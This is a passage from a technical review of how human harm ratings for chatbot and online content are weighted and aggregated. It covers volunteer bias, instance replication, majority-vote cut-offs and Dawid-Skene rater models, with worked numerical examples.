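Raters choose to do this work, and their reasons for choosing it may also affect their ratings. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be keener than most to label photographs of possible violations, and may also see violations where others see none. They expect similar links in many labeling tasks, and point out that weighting can remove the resulting bias only if it uses the characteristics that affect both participation and labels. Weighting raters by age and gender would still leave too many annoyed cyclists in every age group.

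In the proof, the z(a) of the whole group then has to give way to the rate among its volunteers. The expected error of the weighted estimate becomes

sum over groups of p(a) × (volunteers' rate − whole group's rate)

Weighting can make an estimate less accurate. In the school, the four teachers on the panel called 25% of the answers unsafe. Suppose all the school's teachers would have called 35% unsafe, and the six students are typical. The true balanced rate is then 42.5%. The unweighted panel's rate of 40% is 2.5 points too low, while the weighted estimate of 37.5% is 5 points too low. The error grew because weighting gave more influence to the teachers, whose volunteers were not typical.

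Surveys offer a way to measure this problem because some of their answers can be checked against official statistics. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used more than 30,000 interviews with online volunteers that the Pew Research Center had bought from three suppliers. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and household size. Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error only to 7.6 points.

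The suppliers had already filled demographic quotas, which left less for the weights to correct. But the remaining error shows that volunteers who match the population's demographics can still be unrepresentative in other ways. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christian identity to the weights reduced the error by another 1.4 points on average. The best of the 14 combinations of method and variables lowered the error to 6 points, about 30% below the original. The choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method, especially for questions closely related to those variables. On political engagement, demographic weights removed 2.9 of the 22.3 points of error, and the fuller set removed 11.7.

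Evaluators could similarly weight a harm panel by a trait more closely related to harm judgements than race or age. Raters' experience of toxicity online is a plausible candidate because it predicted harm scores in PluriHarms, but evaluators would also need to know how common that experience is in the target population.

Recruiting more volunteers did not reduce the average error. With the fuller set of variables and raking, a common weighting method, the error was 6.3 points with both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews. The margin of error fell from 1.8 to 0.5 points, so the larger samples looked more precise but were no more accurate.

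Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 Americans each and weighted all six in the same way. Three samples consisted of online volunteers, and the other three came from panels recruited through randomly chosen home addresses. Across 28 benchmarks, the volunteers' answers were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the address-based panels' answers by 2.6.

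The volunteers' average error was 10.8 points for Hispanic adults and 11.2 for adults under 30, compared with 3.6 for each group in the address-based panels. Changing a group's overall weight can't correct errors within it. If an evaluator gives Hispanic volunteers more weight because there are too few of them, the error in their answers also gets more weight.

Mercer and Lau trace much of the error to "bogus respondents", people who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say "Yes". Among the volunteers, 8% of adults and 19% of Hispanic adults answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the address-based panels. Such people would especially distort results on a form like the one in DICES, where a single "Yes" makes the whole rating unsafe. If 19% of a group called everything unsafe and the rest called 30% of items unsafe, the group rate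 would be 43%. Attention checks can remove some of these raters. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that some crowdworkers also misreport their demographics to protect their privacy. Their ratings then receive another group's weight.

These errors may be larger or smaller in harm ratings, because questions about smoking or voting differ from judgements about a chatbot. But harm ratings have no official statistic to compare them with, so an evaluator who weights a panel of volunteers cannot measure the remaining error as directly.

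### Weights as chances of selection

Weights can set each rater's chance of selection for a smaller panel instead of multiplying the rater's vote. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) uses weights this way to study decisions about removing online comments. Its data come from 16,221 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment had only about five ratings, so many comments have none from at least one racial group, and separate race weights for each comment would often be impossible to calculate.

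Chen and Lee calculated respondents' weights by raking. This method adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one attribute, such as gender, then does the same for the next, such as education. Matching education can disturb the gender balance, so the method repeats the cycle until every attribute matches. Raking needs only the population's total for each attribute, not for every combination. It also let Chen and Lee change the share of women while keeping the other attributes at their population levels, so that a difference between two panels would not come from education, for example.

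In each of 2,000 runs, Chen and Lee drew a panel of 20 people. For each comment that anyone on the panel had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and used that person's recorded judgement to decide whether the comment stayed up. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity perceived by women and by men. As men's share of the panel rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

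The overall removal rate probably changed much less. With other attributes held constant, women wanted to remove 33% of comments and men 30%, so by the composition formula the same shift would lower the removal rate by about 2.4 points. This suggests that the panel's makeup affected which comments were removed more than how many. An evaluator who compares only average harm rates before and after weighting could miss most of such a change.

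On panels matched to the American population, as on the others that Chen and Lee modelled on real populations, lesbian, gay and bisexual users had smaller reductions than everyone else. Their reductions were as large as other users' only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up about 40% of the panel. Population weights give a small group little influence, which is appropriate if the target is the population, but an evaluator may have reasons to choose a different target. The raked panels still consist of Mechanical Turk workers, so the problem of untypical volunteers remains.

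### Copying ratings instead of weighting them

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which turns the weights into whole numbers and copies the ratings of underrepresented groups. They designed PAIR for ratings used to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into classes such as offensive and inoffensive.

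Suppose a tweet has six ratings from group A and three from group B, and the population is half A and half B. Post-stratification gives each A rating a weight of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 and each B rating a weight of 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so PAIR may multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each A rating then appears once and each B rating twice, which gives six ratings from each group.

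If two of the six A raters and two of the three B raters called the tweet offensive, the original share is 4 out of 9, or 44%. Copying the B ratings raises it to 6 out of 12, or 50%, the same share that weighted majority voting would give. The copies add no new opinions, so the B half of the data still comes from only three people.

Unlike weighting, PAIR also has to round the weights to whole numbers. The school's weights of 0.83 and 1.25 both round to 1, so PAIR would copy no ratings and leave the imbalance uncorrected. Multiplying the weights by 2.4 before rounding gives 2 and 3, which turns one rating from each of six students and four teachers into twelve ratings per group.

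### The test of PAIR on 3,000 tweets

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 English-language tweets that people had rated for offensive language and hate speech. They took 12 ratings of each tweet and calculated the share that called it offensive. They then simulated a population of raters, half type A and half type B. A type A rater's chance of calling a tweet offensive was that share minus a fixed amount, with a minimum of zero, and a type B rater's chance was the share plus the same amount, with a maximum of 100%. They tried six amounts, from 5 to 30 percentage points.

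For each step they built four sets of ratings:

| Set | A ratings per tweet | B ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 ratings | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 ratings | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

The unbalanced sets had lower rates of offensive language than the representative set. The expected shortfall under the composition formula is at most a third of the adjustment with six A and three B ratings, or 10 points at the largest setting. It is at most half with nine A and three B ratings, or 15 points. After PAIR, the rate was close to that of the representative set at every setting.

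The unbiasedness proof predicts this recovery because the simulation meets the proof's conditions by design. Both types rated every tweet, and Eckman and colleagues unbalanced the panel by deleting B ratings at random, so the remaining B raters were typical of their type. The test therefore shows that copying works as intended when raters are typical of their type, but not whether it works when volunteers are atypical.

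They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on each set. They measured each model's calibration error as the average distance between its predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of people who called it offensive. For offensive language, the model trained on the adjusted ratings was about as well calibrated as the one trained on the representative ratings. Models trained on unbalanced ratings had larger errors, which grew as the two types' ratings diverged.

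The F1 score hardly differed between the four sets. It combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags, and it uses only yes-or-no predictions. If an unbalanced panel lowers the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive from 80% to 70%, the tweet still counts as offensive and F1 stays the same, but calibration gets worse. A developer who checks only F1 could wrongly conclude that the panel's make-up doesn't matter.

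For hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the ratings, PAIR did not reliably improve either measure. At adjustments of 10 to 20 points, the representative set produced the worst-calibrated model. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech together with the design of their simulation, and an example shows how the two could combine. If 5% of the original raters called a tweet hateful and the adjustment is 20 points, a type A rater's chance of calling it hateful can fall only to zero, while a type B rater's rises to 25%. The representative set therefore averages 12.5%. With six A and three B ratings, the average is 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5%. The calibration formula compares predictions with the original share, so the unbalanced panel would score better on tweets like this one.

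The results for hate speech looked better when Eckman and colleagues repeated the analysis on tweets with original shares between 40% and 60%, where the adjustment never reaches zero or 100%. The adjusted and representative sets performed similarly, and both showed signs of doing better than the unbalanced ones. Only 360 tweets were in this range for hate speech and 267 for offensive language. The researchers also created each set of ratings only once per setting, so some of the differences may come from chance in the simulated ratings.

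The tweets and original ratings are real, but the differences between groups are simulated and mostly larger than those in DICES-350. A 5-point adjustment puts the two types of rater up to 10 points apart, about the gap between White and Asian raters, and a 30-point adjustment puts them up to 60 points apart. At the 5-point setting, using six A and three B raters instead of equal numbers would lower the expected rate of offensive language by at most 1.7 points. In the simulation, rater type also accounts for every systematic difference. Real groups overlap, and their members disagree for reasons that demographic labels don't capture.

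## What a safe-or-unsafe verdict does to the weights

Reweighting a panel often moves an item's unsafe share by only a few points. The average harm rate also moves by a few points, but the verdict harm rate can jump, because an item counts in full once its unsafe share passes half and otherwise not at all.

| | Group A | Group B | 80% A, 20% B | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, unsafe share | 20% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
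| Item 2, unsafe share | 40% | 70% | 46% | 55% |
| Item 3, unsafe share | 45% | 60% | 48% | 52.5% |
| Average harm rate | 35% | 56.7% | 39.3% | 45.8% |
| Verdict harm rate | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Going from the 80/20 panel to equal weights, with every rater's answers unchanged, raises the average harm rate by 6.5 points. It raises the verdict harm rate from zero to two thirds, because items 2 and 3 were both just short of a majority under the 80/20 panel.

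If a share a of group A and a share b of group B call an item unsafe, the item reaches half when group B's weight is

tipping weight = (0.5 − a) / (b − a)

The verdicts on items 2 and 3 both change when group B's weight is exactly one third. The verdict on item 1 never changes, since neither group has an unsafe majority on it. Above one third, group B's weight no longer affects the verdicts. Raising it from 40% to 100% would add 13 points to the average harm rate but leave the verdict harm rate unchanged.

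Reweighting the rater groups can change an item's verdict only if the groups' majorities disagree on that item. It can therefore change the verdict harm rate by at most the share of such items in the test set, and an evaluator can count them before choosing any weights.

Unlike the average harm rate, the verdict harm rate can fall outside the range of the groups' own rates. Suppose 90% of group A and 40% of group B call one item unsafe, and the reverse holds for a second item. Each group alone would find one of the two items unsafe, for a verdict harm rate of 50%. With equal weights, both items have an unsafe share of 65%, so the verdict harm rate is 100%.

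### One conversation and its "unsure" answers

Suppose a panel of only White and Black raters judges the "lynching tree" conversation from DICES-350, which 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called unsafe. The tipping weight for Black raters, at which the unsafe share reaches 50%, is (0.50 − 0.36) / (0.70 − 0.36), or about 41%. If Black raters have 20% of the weight, the unsafe share is 42.8% and the verdict is "safe". If the two groups have equal weight, the share is 53% and the verdict is "unsafe". Moving from 20% to equal weight on this conversation alone would raise the average harm rate across all 350 conversations by 0.03 percentage points and the verdict harm rate by 0.29 points.

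The 41% is uncertain. If one more of the 25 White raters had called the conversation unsafe, the tipping weight would have been about 33%.

The tipping weight also depends on how the evaluator counts "unsure" answers. Homan and colleagues do not break down the eight unsure raters by race. The 41% figure comes from counting their answers as not unsafe. If the same proportion of each group was unsure (7.7%), leaving those answers out would lower the tipping weight to about 30%, and counting them as unsafe would lower it to about 19%. If all eight were White, "unsafe" would beat "safe" by nine votes to eight even among White raters, so leaving out the unsure answers would make the verdict "unsafe" whatever the weights.

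Any scale with more than two answers raises the same problem. HateXplain is a collection of social media posts labelled "hate", "offensive" or "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of the disagreement between HateXplain's raters is between "hate" and "offensive". Counting both classes as harmful removes that disagreement, but if only "hate" counts, many verdicts depend on it.

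Whether the harmful classes are merged before or after counting the votes can also change the verdict. If four of ten raters choose "normal", three "offensive" and three "hate", the most popular answer is "normal", although six raters found the post harmful. Merging "offensive" and "hate" before the count makes the verdict "harmful", by six votes to four.

### What the cut-off does to measured prevalence

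*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements by majority vote. An evaluator can also set the cut-off for calling an item unsafe at 30% or 70% of the votes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the cut-off "a policy determination".

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how much the choice matters for 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd raters had judged for toxicity.

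| Share of raters needed for a "toxic" verdict | Comments declared toxic |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 1.6% |

The same votes can produce a prevalence of 14.3% or 1.6%. Raters picked at random, one per comment, call 10.0% of the comments toxic, so the average harm rate is about 10%.

When a comment has few raters, different cut-offs can give the same verdict. About two thirds of these comments have exactly four raters, so for them cut-offs of 30%, 40% and 50% all require two toxic votes. The whole difference between 14.3% and 7.6% therefore comes from the remaining third. Many of those comments are probably disputed, since the platform seems to have added raters when the first four disagreed.

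These figures also show that a verdict harm rate can be less sensitive to weights than an average harm rate. If reweighting raised every comment's toxic share by ten percentage points, the average harm rate would double from 10% to 20%. The verdict harm rate at a 50% cut-off would rise only from 7.6% to 10.8%, because only comments that already had a toxic share of at least 40% would reach the cut-off. Verdicts are most sensitive to weights when many items lie close to the cut-off, as is likely in PluriHarms.

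Adding raters can change the verdict harm rate even if the panel's mix stays the same. Yue and Vance estimate that a majority of infinitely many raters would call 6.5% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the actual majorities and 10.0% for single raters. The rate is higher with few raters because chance gives a toxic verdict to some comments that most raters would find acceptable, and such comments far outnumber clearly toxic ones. The 6.5% is approximate because it comes from a statistical model that does not reproduce all the patterns in the votes. Still, an evaluator who compares one model's verdict harm rate from a panel of three with another's from a panel of thirty could mistake an effect of panel size for a difference between the models.

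The wording of the task can also push items over the cut-off. Raters of these comments had to choose one answer, even if two seemed reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues modelled what would happen if some raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With a 50% cut-off, measured prevalence doubled when this was true of 5% of those answers.

That doubling may not hold for news comments in general. If "toxic" and "very toxic" answers are combined, the extra 5% can change the verdict only for comments with a combined share between 47.4% and 50%. In Yue and Vance's much larger set from the same source, even lowering the cut-off to 40% raises prevalence by less than half.

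A verdict also discards information that helps compare models. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, simulated ratings based on several datasets, including DICES-350, and compared a model that matched the raters' distribution of answers with one whose distribution was 30% noise. On the DICES-based data, it took 500 ratings to tell the two apart using each item's full vote shares, and 1,000 using only the most popular answers. However, the best design with 500 ratings used 80 raters per item, which left only about six items, far too few to cover the range of harms a chatbot might cause.

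### Other ways to reach a verdict

An evaluator who worries about missing harms that a minority sees can lower the cut-off. At 40%, two of the three items in the first example are unsafe on both the 80/20 panel and the equally weighted one. A lower cut-off catches more items that a large minority objects to, but it also flags more that most people find acceptable. Verdicts can still depend on the weights. At a cut-off of 25%, only item 1 would change from safe to unsafe under equal weighting, because its unsafe share rises from 24% to 30%.

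Under another rule, an item counts as unsafe if a majority of any group calls it unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar approach. It models each demographic group's judgements as a set of rules, and finds that most groups' rules mark as unsafe some items that the overall majority labeled safe. Adding those rules to the majority's would flag these items too.

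An any-group rule makes the weights irrelevant. Items 2 and 3 are unsafe because a majority of group B rated them unsafe, whether group B has 5% of the weight or 50%. The "lynching tree" conversation is unsafe because a majority of Black raters rated it unsafe. A larger group can no longer outvote a smaller one, but an item now counts as harmful even if every other group accepts it. The evaluator still has to decide which groups to include, and adding a group can raise the verdict harm rate but never lower it.

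When groups are small, chance alone can greatly raise the harm rate measured under an any-group rule, which labels an item unsafe if most raters in at least one group do. Suppose 30% of the people in each of five groups would call an item unsafe, so no group has an unsafe majority. If five raters represent each group, each panel still has a 16% chance of an unsafe majority, and the chance that at least one panel has one is 59%. A simple majority of the same 25 raters would wrongly label the item unsafe only 1.7% of the time. With 25 raters per group, the any-group rule's error rate falls to about 8%.

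Such errors are especially damaging when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyzes labels from a language model, but its arithmetic also applies to panels:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful items caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe items wrongly flagged

If 0.1% of items are harmful, and the labels catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 0.1% of safe items, the measured rate is 0.19%, and about half of the flagged items are safe. If a rule that flags an item when any group objects wrongly flagged 8% of safe items, the measured rate would be about 9% for a model whose true rate was 1%. An evaluator can reduce false flags by requiring strong evidence that most of a group objects, but small groups will then rarely provide enough evidence to flag anything.

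Reporting the highest group rate avoids verdicts. That rate is 56.7% in the three-item example and 39.1% in DICES-350, and it is a useful upper bound for any mix of the groups. It overestimates the rate for the whole population whenever the groups differ, and chance inflates it further because the highest of several noisy rates tends to be high partly by luck.

The highest group rate can still hide disagreement about particular items. In the example where the groups object to different items, both group rates are 65%, but 90% of one group or the other call each item unsafe. Averaging the highest group share on each item would give 90%. This protects people who object strongly to particular items, but the result is higher than either group's overall rate.

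### Experts against the crowd's majority

DICES-350 includes expert labels that can be compared with the crowd's majority verdict. An in-house trust and safety expert labeled every conversation, and five other experts checked the labels. These experts also write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, or about 105, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe". The reverse happened on 4%, or about 14.

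The harm rate from the experts' verdicts was about 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. Most individual raters passed many conversations that the experts did not, even though counting any "Yes" as unsafe made those raters look stricter.

The comparison does not show that majority voting caused the gap. If about 45% of raters had objected to most of the 105 conversations, lowering the cut-off to 40% would bring the crowd's verdicts much closer to the experts'. If only 10% had objected, no reasonable voting rule would do that, and the more likely explanation would be that experts and raters apply different standards. The public dataset contains the individual ratings, so researchers can test this.

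The comparison also does not show that the experts were right. People who write safety guidelines may notice violations that others miss, but they may also be stricter than the users whose judgement the evaluation is meant to report. An unbalanced panel does not obviously explain the difference either, since no racial group made up more than a quarter of the raters.

If the experts were right, adding more raters with the same tendencies could make the majority verdict less accurate. When each rater independently has a 40% chance of missing a harmful item, a majority of three misses it 35% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. If each rater's chance is 60%, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of 25 misses it 85%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice, with larger crowds making fewer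 errors in almost every condition. The exceptions were misses in one condition where only 10% of items were positive, and false alarms in one where 90% were. In both cases, individual raters already made that error more than half the time.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives conditions under which majority voting achieves the lowest possible labeling error, and gives a way to check whether real data meet them. "Error" here means a departure from the correct label, which depends on the target population when groups disagree about what is acceptable.

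*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on data labeling, argues that majority voting discriminates against marginalized groups and that its results typically reflect a Western, White and male perspective. White raters were a minority in DICES-350, so that description does not fit every panel, but majority voting disadvantages small groups more generally. If a group with 20% of the weight unanimously calls an item unsafe, the verdict is still "safe" unless at least 37.5% of the other raters agree. Raising the group's weight to 30% lowers that requirement to 28.6%.

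## Data splitting and models of rater reliability

Sample weighting corrects the mix of groups on a panel, but within a group it counts careful and careless raters equally. Models of rater reliability estimate each rater's accuracy and give inaccurate raters less influence. They measure accuracy largely by agreement with other raters, so when a small group honestly disagrees with a large one, they can undermine fair weighting by reducing the small group's influence.

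### The Dawid-Skene model

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known of these methods in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has one true class, which nobody observes directly. Each rater has an error table, usually called a confusion matrix, with the chance of each answer for each true class. A table for one rater might look like this:

| | Rater says "unsafe" | Rater says "safe" |
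|---|---|---|
| Item is truly unsafe | 90% | 10% |
| Item is truly safe | 20% | 80% |

This rater misses a tenth of the unsafe items and wrongly flags a fifth of the safe ones. Someone who answers at random would have 50% in every cell.

If the true classes were known, filling in the tables would be a matter of counting. If the tables were known, working out the likely classes would be easy too. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

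1. Start with a guess at each item's class, such as its vote share.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate every rater's error table and how common each class is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, an uncertain item counts partly as unsafe and partly as safe. Suppose the current estimates give one item a 90% probability of being unsafe and another 20%, and a rater calls only the first one unsafe. The expected number of unsafe items is 1.1, of which the rater caught 0.9, so the rater's estimated chance of catching an unsafe item is 0.9/1.1, or 82%.

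In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a class is proportional to how common that class is, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if the item belonged to that class. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that multiplying these chances requires raters' answers to be independent given the item's true class.

The Dawid-Skene model is useful when items have right answers and some raters are unreliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three ratings per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2% of the true labels, and majority voting recovered 81.2%. Without the two bad raters, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

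### How a 6–4 vote becomes near certainty

Ueda and colleagues show what the model does to an item that divides people. Ten raters, each 90% accurate on both classes, vote 6–4 for "unsafe". If both classes are equally common, step 3 gives

probability of unsafe = (0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴) / (0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶) ≈ 0.988

The plain soft label is (0.6, 0.4), and Dawid-Skene turns it into (0.988, 0.012). The four "safe" votes cancel four of the six "unsafe" votes, and each of the remaining two multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by nine. The result therefore depends on the margin, not the proportion. A 51–49 vote among a hundred such raters would also give 98.8%, and 52–48 would give 99.98%. The 6–4 vote would give 60% only if the raters were about 55% accurate.

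The 98.8% is a sensible estimate of the probability that the item's one true class is "unsafe", but it gives almost no information about how many people would call the item unsafe. If every item in a test set had a 6–4 vote, Dawid-Skene with these tables would raise the average harm rate from 60% to 98.8%, almost the same as the verdict harm rate.

Dawid-Skene again pushed its estimates towards 0 and 1 when the tables were estimated from the data. Ueda and colleagues simulated 15 raters and 1,000 items. For half the items, 70% of people would choose a given class, and for the other half, 30% would. Once the model assigns most items to their majority class, raters look about 70% accurate, and at that accuracy a 10–5 vote gives the majority class a probability of 98.6%.

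*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) found the same effect in real safety ratings. Kohli ran Dawid-Skene on random subsets of 3 to 20 ratings per conversation from both DICES sets. The model assigned more than 99% probability to one class for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350.

Kohli then measured how far the resulting soft labels were from the full panel's vote shares, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With ten ratings per conversation from DICES-350, the divergence was 0.014 for plain vote shares and 0.107 for Dawid-Skene. With twenty, it fell to 0.006 for vote shares but barely changed for Dawid-Skene, at 0.106. As Kohli acknowledges, this comparison takes the full panel's vote shares as the standard. Someone who believes that each conversation has a true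 class would not expect a good estimate to match those shares.

In Kohli's estimated error tables, raters correctly recognize 50% to 61% of safe conversations, barely better than chance, and 78% to 83% of unsafe ones. The names of the two classes may be swapped, since raters who called at least 39% of safe conversations unsafe could hardly have produced the "safe" majority that Aroyo and colleagues report. Either way, the model attributed disagreement about the class with lower accuracy to incompetent raters.

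### Soft Dawid-Skene

Ueda and colleagues' alternative, Soft Dawid-Skene, keeps the error tables but gives each item a true proportion instead of a true class. The chance that a rater says "unsafe" is then

share unsafe × chance of saying "unsafe" if unsafe + share safe × chance of saying "unsafe" if safe

A rater who is 90% accurate has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, chance of voting unsafe on an item with a true soft label of 60% unsafe. In the original model, all ten raters react to the same hidden class, so four votes against that class must be mistakes. In the soft version, some raters can dissent because the item is 40% safe. If every rater's table is fixed at 90% accuracy, the best-fitting soft label for a 6–4 vote for unsafe is 62.5% unsafe.

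Estimation starts from the vote shares and again alternates, first adjusting the error tables and then the soft labels. Neither step has a simple formula, so both require a numerical search for the best values, which makes the method slower. Ueda and colleagues also add prior distributions, which can keep the tables from taking extreme values when a rater has given few ratings.

In their first test, 1,000 simulated raters with an average accuracy of 90% each judged the same 100 items. The true soft labels were mostly near 50%. The average error was 0.021 for plain vote shares, 0.414 for Dawid-Skene and 0.016 for Soft Dawid-Skene. Two Bayesian extensions of Dawid-Skene did as badly as the original. Rounding every true soft label to 0 or 1 would produce about the same error as Dawid-Skene, because the labels were on average 41 points from the nearer of 0% and 100%.

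The half-point difference between vote shares and Soft Dawid-Skene comes from how Ueda and colleagues define the truth in this test. They generated the ratings from the Soft Dawid-Skene model itself, and the true label is the proportion before raters make errors. With 90% accurate raters, an item with a true label of 70% gets 66% of the votes on average, however many people vote. Unlike vote shares, the soft model can correct that figure back towards 70%.

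By the paper's general definition, however, the true soft label here would be 66%, the vote share in a large panel. An evaluator who prefers 70% has to believe that the four-point difference comes from accidental rating errors. If it reflects sincere opinions, the correction removes those opinions.

Slips are a problem when some raters don't try. In another simulation, Ueda and colleagues added up to 1,000 spammers, who answered at random, to 1,000 ordinary raters. With equal numbers of each, an item that ordinary raters call unsafe 66% of the time would get unsafe votes from 58% of the whole panel. Adding spammers increased the error of plain voting, but it increased Soft Dawid-Skene's error relatively little, because the model can give a random rater an error table with 50% in every cell. That rater's answers then don't affect the soft labels.

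### Splitting the ratings by group

None of these models uses raters' demographic attributes, so Ueda and colleagues combine them with a fairness option. Data splitting separates the ratings by group, runs the chosen model on each group alone, and averages the results with the target shares:

combined soft label = sum over groups of p(a) × soft label from group a

For plain vote shares, calculating each group's share separately and averaging them by target share gives the same result as sample weighting. On the school's first item, the unsafe share is 83.3% among students (five of six) and 50% among teachers (two of four). With equal target shares, these average 66.7%, the same as the weighted vote, because both methods divide each group's votes by the number of its raters.

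The two options can give different results when a model estimates a hidden class. The table shows the result for the school's first item, assuming that every rater is 90% accurate and that sample weights multiply each rating's contribution to the log-likelihood.

| Model | With sample weighting | With data splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 99.9% | 75.0% |
| Soft Dawid-Skene | 70.8% | 70.8% |

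With sample weighting, Dawid-Skene combines the weighted votes of both groups into one near-certain verdict. Data splitting runs it on each group separately, giving almost 100% for the students and 50% for the evenly divided teachers, for an average of 75%. This preserves the disagreement between the groups but not the disagreement among the students. If both groups had clear majorities, the average would almost have to be about 0%, 50% or 100%.

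Soft Dawid-Skene gives the same result both ways in this example only because all the error tables are fixed and equal. In practice, the model has to estimate them, and the estimates depend on which raters it is fitted to together. Suppose a panel has 80 students and 20 teachers, the two groups disagree on 30% of items, and every rater follows their own group's view 95% of the time. If the original Dawid-Skene model is fitted to both groups together, the hidden class will mostly match the students' view. Students will look 95% accurate and teachers 68%, although the teachers are just as consistent.

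At those accuracies, one student's vote shifts the log-odds about 3.9 times as much as one teacher's. Students also outnumber teachers four to one, so weighting the sample to give both groups equal shares would count each teacher's vote four times as much as a student's. That would do little more than offset the teachers' lower accuracy scores. With data splitting, the model compares teachers only with other teachers and estimates that all 100 raters are about 95% accurate.

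Data splitting leaves less data for each estimate, because the model must estimate each group's results from that group's ratings alone. A group of four teachers provides little information about an item, and even less about which teacher is unreliable. As with sample weighting, each item also needs at least one rating from every group.

### GroupAnno

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2022) presents GroupAnno, a model that keeps all the ratings together and lets the error tables differ by group. It was developed after comparing groups of raters in a collection of Wikipedia comments. Of the comments that both groups had judged, native speakers of English called 16.9% toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%. GroupAnno models a rater's chance of recognizing each class as the sum of an overall average, an effect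 for each demographic group the rater belongs to, and a personal effect.

They mainly wanted to handle raters who have given few answers. An error table is hard to estimate from five ratings, but the rater's group provides a starting point. Ueda and colleagues use a simplified version that averages a rater's personal table with the group's table. If the personal table gives a 96% chance of recognizing an unsafe item and the group's gives 80%, the model uses 88%.

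Ueda and colleagues hoped that the group tables would account for differences between groups, so that the panel's mix would not affect the soft labels. They tried taking the soft labels directly from the fitted model, and also recalculating them once at the end with sample weights and with each group's table in place of the individual tables.

The original method treats a group's differences from the inferred true label as bias to remove. That makes sense if, say, non-native speakers miss an insult because they don't know the word, but less sense if a group has a different view of what is harmful. Liu and colleagues' tests on the Wikipedia data can't show which case applies to disputed items, because they took the majority answer as the truth and used only comments on which more than 80% of ratings agreed.

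### Tests on unbalanced panels

Ueda and colleagues compared the fairness options on simulated ratings from two groups. Each rater's error table gave equal weight to a personal part, with an average accuracy of 90%, and a part shared by the rater's group. The shared part always produced class 1 in the first group and class 2 in the second. For an item with a true soft label of 70% for class 1, raters in the first group would choose class 1 in 83% of ratings and raters in the second in 33%. This 50-point gap is almost five times the gap between Asian and White raters in DICES-350.

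With 200 raters in the first group and 400 in the second, weighted majority voting had the smallest average error for 100 items, and Soft Dawid-Skene with data splitting was the most accurate for about 150 items or more. Ueda and colleagues also varied the size of the first group from 40 to 200 raters and made the second group one, two or three times as large. Weighted majority voting was the most accurate method when there were few raters.

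Soft Dawid-Skene needs many items because it estimates two numbers for each rater, or 1,200 numbers for 600 raters. Each additional item adds evidence about all of these numbers. Weighted voting estimates nothing about individual raters, so it works on small datasets, but its accuracy on each item does not improve as the dataset grows.

The test's definition of the true label also favoured Soft Dawid-Skene. In the example with a true label of 70%, the plain vote share would average about 50% and the weighted share 58%. Weighting corrects for the unequal group sizes, so the weighted share matches the result from a very large balanced panel, but the test still counts the 12-point gap between 58% and 70% as error. For an evaluator who wants to estimate a balanced panel's result, weighted voting therefore performed better than its score suggests.

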